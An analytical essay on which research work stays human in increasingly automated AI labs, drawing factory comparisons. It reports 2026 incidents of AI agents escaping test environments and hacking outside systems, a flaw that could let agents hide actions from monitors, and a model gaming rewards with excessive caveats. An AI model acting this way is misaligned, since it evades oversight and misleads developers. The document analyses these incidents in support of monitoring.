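A rough calculation suggests that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would need between 5 and 13 full-time technicians to repair its servers. If 2 to 5 per cent of the servers fail each month, technicians have to repair between 250 and 625 a month, or 8 to 21 a day. The calculation uses a working year of 1,700 hours and assumes that each repair takes three hours. It leaves out the people who look after the power supply and cooling.

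These repairs can wait if the owner keeps spare servers. With 1 per cent of the servers as spares, 125 in all, a training run could continue for 6 to 15 days before the spares ran out. This is a long time to run unattended by factory standards, although a single GPU job on the same cluster would stop every half hour without automatic recovery. Technicians could do a week's repairs in one visit, as crews do on offshore platforms.

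However, the calculation assumes that servers fail one at a time. ByteDance tested its system against a network switch failure that disconnected 32 servers at once, and a cooling failure could stop many more. Idle accelerators are also expensive, so an owner may prefer to have someone on site, for the same reason that the owners of chip plants do.

A server should be easier for a robot to handle than the inside of a car, because servers are rigid and slide out of their racks, though the cables behind them bend. But a robot that replaced servers would save the wages of only perhaps a dozen people, and it would need maintenance. On these figures, people still do this job mainly because of cost. Finding out which part has failed is harder to automate and may still require people.

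### When an AI agent breaks the rules

In 2026 the most disruptive exceptions in AI labs came from the models. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out tasks. In July, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

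OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

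Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had three incidents of its own in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused the riskier RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by 31 August, as had most of the RL training. Some environments were still waiting for people to review them and others for better monitoring software, so people did the reviewing partly out of necessity.

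Neither company's monitoring had been good enough. Anthropic's earliest incident occurred in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given it no warning of such severe misbehaviour.

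OpenAI had to stop again on 20 September, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It tightened its security, then had teams of AI agents try to break out and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying training resumed on 1 October.

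AI agents did part of the security testing, which is indirect labour, but outsiders found problems too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

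### Who stops a run, and who restarts it

Software now makes some of the decisions to stop. At Anthropic, if a monitor detects an agent trying to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's August rules involve people before the activity is stopped. When the company's monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

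The OpenAI rule is unusual because it requires teams to justify continuing rather than stopping. It would have helped at Anthropic, whose own reviews found that people had sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms and left flawed training environments in use. But it is slower than an automatic stop. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something, so an agent could continue for an hour. The monitoring also uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it covers.

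Human review can become a bottleneck even without an emergency. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating RL environments faster than it could check them. Software did much of the checking, but it had increased the number of cases that needed a person, because someone had to rule on each environment it flagged. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use and reinstated the faulty ones only after repairs.

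In February, Anthropic had also undone three days of RL training on a model called Mythos Preview. Staff noticed that the model was gaming its rewards, for example by adding excessive caveats to score well on honesty, so they restored an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments. The computers had worked properly throughout, so nothing triggered automatic recovery. People had to recognise the problem and decide to discard the work.

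These decisions also affected many people outside the training teams. Starting in April, before the July incidents came to light, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers, along with researchers from pretraining and RL, to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. OpenAI's announcements in August and September describe substantial engineering work but do not include the number of staff moved.

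Anthropic then delayed a training run even though no incident had forced it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

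UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were making the same move. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The author still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its investor prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

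Companies have people decide whether to resume training mainly by choice. Software could restart it as soon as every automatic test passed, much as ByteRobust restarts a job after a crash. But the tests had missed the earlier incidents, and a company that resumes too soon is responsible for whatever its agents do next.

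## Which research work would stay with people in an automated AI lab

Software can restart a crashed training run, but someone has to decide what to train and judge whether the result is any good. A research project at an AI lab has roughly six steps, and each resembles a kind of factory work.

| Research step | Closest factory work | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding which product to make | A factory can make one product for years, but a lab rarely needs the same answer twice |
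| Designing an experiment | Designing the process and fixtures | A bad fixture usually shows up in the trial run, whereas a badly designed experiment can run perfectly |
| Writing the code | Making the parts | Code costs nothing to copy |
| Running the experiment | Running and tending the machines | Any spare server can take over from a broken one |
| Judging the result | Inspection | An inspector can compare a part with a drawing, but nobody has a drawing of a discovery |
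| Deciding what to build or release | Approving a batch for shipment | An AI model can do harm before anyone releases it |

Writing code is the hardest research step to match to a kind of factory work. Programming a factory machine counts as indirect labour, because customers buy the pump housings the machine makes, not the program. In an AI lab, code instructs the machines but is also much of what the staff produce, so writing it is closer to direct labour. Choosing questions, designing experiments and judging results correspond to the planning, engineering and quality work that factories kept after most of their operators had gone.

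### Anthropic's automation index

_Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, lists more than 60 tasks that make up AI research and development and rates how far AI had automated each one, from 0 to 5. O*NET is an American database that breaks jobs down into tasks. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At level 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. AI finishes the task with little or no human involvement only at level 5.

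In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, used this scale to estimate how much of its own research AI was doing. The index is one of three measurements in the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude worked at level 4, labelled "leads", in 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. No measured area had reached level 5. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at level 3, where people still make the decisions.

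Someone has to supervise and approve everything Claude does at level 4, and the index doesn't measure how many hours that takes, so the 26 per cent doesn't mean that a quarter of the human work had gone. If a factory owner reported that robots "led" a quarter of production, readers similarly wouldn't know how many hours people spent supervising them.

The rating method has weaknesses too. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic worked from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". A rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error, but it may exaggerate how suddenly the work changed, because many tasks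 could have moved from just below level 4 to just above it.

Anthropic's monitoring figures are closer to a factory's staffing numbers. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Software checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per 1,000, so people looked at about one transcript in every one to two million.

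This is a very small workload for 30,000 agents, but it includes only suspected misbehaviour. When an agent misunderstands its task or gets stuck, the equivalent of a jammed feeder in a factory, the researcher who assigned the task has to sort it out.

### Writing code and running experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a rough measure of these ordinary stops. It reports that over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers the six months before the September report. An AI classifier sorted the sessions, and the company left out those with uncertain outcomes. A one-sentence correction and an afternoon of rewriting both count as interventions, so the figure doesn't show how much time people spent.

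The formula for a clean run in a factory gives a rough estimate for longer work. If half of all six-hour tasks finish without an intervention, and interventions come at random, one occurs about every 8.7 hours of work, measured in the time a person would have taken. A three-month project of about 500 working hours would need nearly 60 interventions. The real number would probably be higher, because more than half of the tasks needed help and long projects contain difficulties that short tasks don't.

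Even so, researchers at OpenAI were delegating a great deal. Before June 2026, agents ran for fewer hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of output, though, because an agent that tries the same failing fix all night adds to the total.

Agents also took over some indirect labour. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them and worked on other improvements instead. OpenAI's account is partly anecdotal, but posts in one of the main internal help channels also fell. Factories usually automated operators' work long before technicians' work, whereas AI agents were taking on both at about the same time.

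Agents had also become good at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results when given its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the test's ceiling fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper takes a lot of engineering, but somebody has already chosen the question and the method.

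### Designing experiments and judging results

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also do the other steps. They used the research questions of two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it was built for.

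For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for GPUs. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and later extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors, which proved too pessimistic.

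The agents' judgment was much worse. Their first hypotheses resembled the original authors', but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

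An AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper rejected the agents' drafts about fifteen times, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was honest but uninteresting. In factory terms, the system detected the fault but failed to recover from it. However, both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have rejected them, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good paper.

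The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the questions in their own way. These biases would matter more if the papers had narrowly missed acceptance. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced much the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues hadn't yet tested Opus 5 or Fable 5, which were already available, and labs have stronger models that outsiders can't test.

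Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. One of three manuscripts from Sakana's AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. But acceptance is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than it sounds. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many cheaply produced papers and announce only the one that gets in.

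### Choosing the question and deciding what to do with the answer

According to OpenAI, its staff still choose what to research, which ideas and findings deserve more work, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the text that the company's coding agents produced was high-level planning. But the amount of planning text is an unreliable measure of who makes the decisions, since an agent could choose a research direction in one sentence and then write 10,000 lines of code to pursue it.

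A mistake in choosing the question can waste all the work that follows. Tesla's engineers spent months automating the fitting of mats that the car didn't need, and an AI lab could run a hundred flawless experiments on something unimportant. A human researcher might make the same mistake, but would run far fewer experiments before a colleague questioned their purpose.

OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It says that in September 2026 it reached the earlier stage of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as one that could choose its own questions and run experiments while people guide and supervise it less.

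OpenAI describes a researcher that works "under human supervision", so the company could meet its target while people still approve the questions, check the results and decide what to release. Level 5 on Epoch AI's scale would require much more autonomy. Mint describes a level 5 system as one that identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without anybody's involvement.

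### How much faster research had become

The outside organisation METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty.

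Most of this came from AI assisting people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remained in control, though METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Summarising the finding in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

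Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. METR also said its measure relies on easily verified tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

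In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. Still, the gap between twelve and two is about what one would expect if staff finished some tasks very quickly and then had to wait for something else.

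### The limit that human work puts on speed

Suppose a programmer spends 32 hours a week writing code and eight hours reviewing colleagues' code. AI then takes over the writing and does it instantly. If the programmer still reviews code at the old pace, they can review five times as much in a 40-hour week. Faster AI wouldn't raise that number, because the writing already takes no time.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that something similar happened at Anthropic. As Claude produced more code, human review became the bottleneck. The company described this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process nobody has speeded up limits the speed of the whole:

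speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Here h is the share of the original time taken by work that people still do at the old pace, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. As s grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/h but never exceeds it.

| Share that stays human (h) | Rest 10 times as fast | Rest 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
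| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

A lab that automated 95 per cent of its research could therefore go at most 20 times as fast. It would have to make the automated part about 100 times as fast just to get close to that. Computing time alone may make this impossible, because an experiment that takes a week on 1,000 GPUs still takes a week when an agent writes the code.

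Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the same reasoning to coding. If researchers' other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total code output only up to a fixed limit. If the other work had taken half their time, that limit would be twice the original output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling assumptions, and the limit would not hold if people could work around the bottleneck.

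Anthropic's 26 per cent can't be used as the automated share in the formula. If the other 74 per cent of the work had stayed at the old pace, the company could have become at most 1.35 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. It probably sped up more than that because AI also speeds up work that people still direct.

METR's estimate doesn't show how large the human share is either. A twofold speed-up means that at most half of the work stayed at the old pace, so the human share could be 40 per cent or 2 per cent. These would lead to very different speeds once the rest is fully automated.

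This makes it risky to extend the trend to full automation. The commentator thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops its own successors, perhaps less than a year away. METR reported seeing no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

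### When the limit doesn't hold

Letting people and machines work at the same time brings a lab closer to its maximum speed-up but doesn't raise that maximum. If h is 5 per cent and the rest of the work is ten times as fast, reviewing one experiment while agents run the next raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 10.5 times. The speed-up still can't exceed 20 times with the same staff, because each project needs as many human hours as before.

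Hiring more reviewers raises the limit if they can work on different projects at once, but helps much less when each decision on a project depends on the one before it. A lab can also speed up the reviews. If software prepares the evidence so that a review takes half the time, the human share falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent and the limit doubles to 40 times.

People could instead check less of the work. Anthropic already does this, with software that passes people only 50 transcripts a week out of the 100,000 it flags. A lab could have people review one code change in ten and leave the rest to software. This would cut their reviewing time by nine-tenths, but the lab would depend on the software to find faults in code that nobody reads.

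Agents can also make each human decision more valuable. If an agent tries 100 designs and presents the best three, the researcher may take as long as before to choose but has better options. Each project may then achieve more, although the lab completes no more projects than before.

In other cases the human share of the work grows. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. When agents write more code, people also have more to check. At Anthropic in the spring, automatic checks of its training environments also increased the number of cases that needed a human ruling.

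The weakest step can limit quality as well as speed. Economists call a process "O-ring" production if one bad component can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose the value of a research result is the quality of all six steps multiplied together. If each step is at 95 per cent of its ideal quality, the result has 74 per cent of its possible value. If the quality of judging the result falls to 50 per cent, the value drops to 39 per cent, and perfecting the other five steps would raise it only to 50 per cent.

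The papers that Opus 4.8 wrote resemble this case, because the agents ran the experiments competently but drew poor conclusions. On this model, a person who judges results well becomes more valuable as AI improves at everything else, and may judge them better once they no longer have to write code. This advantage ends when AI judges results as well as the person does. Real research is sometimes more forgiving, since a failed experiment can still produce a dataset or tool that others can use.

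### Why the factory pattern could carry over to research

A machine shop can spend a week preparing to make a part and then produce it for years. Research seldom repeats like this, because a discovery only needs to be made once. It therefore resembles a plant that makes only new products and constantly has to set up its machines again. In the earlier example of a plant with 1,000 new products a year, running the machines unattended saved only 2 per cent of the labour.

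How far this applies to an AI lab depends on how much of its research is really new. Some AI development means improving a fixed score, such as how quickly a small language model trains, and Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments of this kind in which agents beat human experts. An agent can try thousands of changes and keep those that improve the score, much as a computer can search for the best cutting speed. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development needs open-ended research instead. If most progress comes from improving scores, the comparison with constant changeover is much weaker than it looks.

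Wrong results are also harder to notice than broken parts. Toyoda's loom stopped when a thread broke, but the agent that wrongly decided no useful signal existed could keep running experiments and produce a neat report. A lab can add automatic checks for mistakes it has seen before, as factories did with sensors, but a new kind of mistake may go unnoticed until someone builds on the result and fails.

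Agents do catch some errors of this kind. During the work on tables, a second model briefly seemed to reverse the main finding, and the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. It is harder for agents to recognise when a correct calculation doesn't support the conclusion.

Bainbridge's argument about fading skills may apply too. Researchers learn to judge experiments partly by running them and seeing them fail. If agents run nearly all the experiments, the next generation of supervisors may have little practice at the work they are supposed to check. OpenAI's emptier office hours are good for productivity, but they may also give researchers fewer chances to learn from other people's failures. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published data on whether its researchers' judgment is getting worse.

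### Why research could lose its human work faster

Fanuc's robots could assemble other robots, but they couldn't design a better gripper or work out why an unfamiliar fault kept recurring. AI agents, however, can repair and redesign many of their tools because those tools are software. Kirgis and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code. It keeps new versions according to their scores on programming tests. Another system, AIDE2, improves the tools and instructions that an automated experiment uses.

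The most important difference from a factory is that an AI lab's agents may be able to do much of what its technicians and engineers do, so indirect as well as direct labour could be automated.

But people have so far set the goal by choosing the tests that the agents in these experiments improve against. Some parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search process also never change. If a test rewards the wrong behavior, an agent that can rewrite its own tools will get better at that behavior. Someone has to notice this and change the test, as Anthropic's staff did when a model learned to earn rewards by adding excessive caveats.

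The other big difference is that AI models can be copied. Volkswagen trained its Hall 54 operators for a year and a half, and each new technician has to learn the job again. Once a model can diagnose a fault, a lab can run thousands of copies of it the same day, as long as it has the computers. Factories lost their human work over decades, one plant and one product at a time, but a lab task could go from mostly human to mostly automatic with the release of a single model.

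A model that reviews the work of an identical model may miss the same errors, just as paired machines on a production line can share a weakness. Using a different model helps, but perhaps not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 come from different companies and failed in very similar ways. A human reviewer can be useful for making different mistakes, even when a model is more accurate on average.

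AI research agents also avoid most of the physical tasks that carmakers failed to automate, such as gripping a soft mat or routing a cable. Factory jobs that stayed with people because robots lacked dexterity are therefore a poor guide to an automated lab, except for server repairs. The comparison is more useful for jobs that stayed with people because someone had to deal with unexpected faults, introduce new products or take responsibility for the outcome.

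### What would show that the human work had gone

A lab could claim to have automated a task when it has only moved the people who do it to another department or to a contractor. Better evidence would cover everyone who does the work and show whether quality held up after the task was automated. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's count of interventions provides this evidence, since neither measures the hours people spend.

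For each task, the table gives the main reason people still did it in 2026 and the evidence that would show they no longer needed to, or no longer did. Several of the reasons are judgments from limited evidence, especially where a company hasn't explained why it keeps a person involved.

| Task that stays with people | Main reason | Evidence that it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | Choice, and probably necessity for the most original ones | Agents allocate a lab's computing for months without approval, and their projects do as well as those people choose |
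| Designing open-ended experiments | Necessity | On new, unpublished questions, experts accept agents' papers as often as researchers' papers, counting every attempt |
| Steering long coding tasks | Necessity | Agents finish nearly all tasks of several days without intervention, and failures don't increase |
| Reviewing code | Necessity and choice | A lab stops reading most changes and later finds no more serious faults than before |
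| Judging results | Necessity | Agents find errors that testers have planted, and accept sound results, as reliably as experts do |
| Investigating suspicious agent behaviour | Necessity and choice | Software reaches the same findings as independent investigators, including in cases that the monitors missed |
| Replacing broken servers | Cost | Technicians' hours per 1,000 servers fall almost to zero, counting contractors |
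| Deciding to release, pause or resume | Choice | The company or the law changes the rule and lets software decide; a better model alone would not be evidence |
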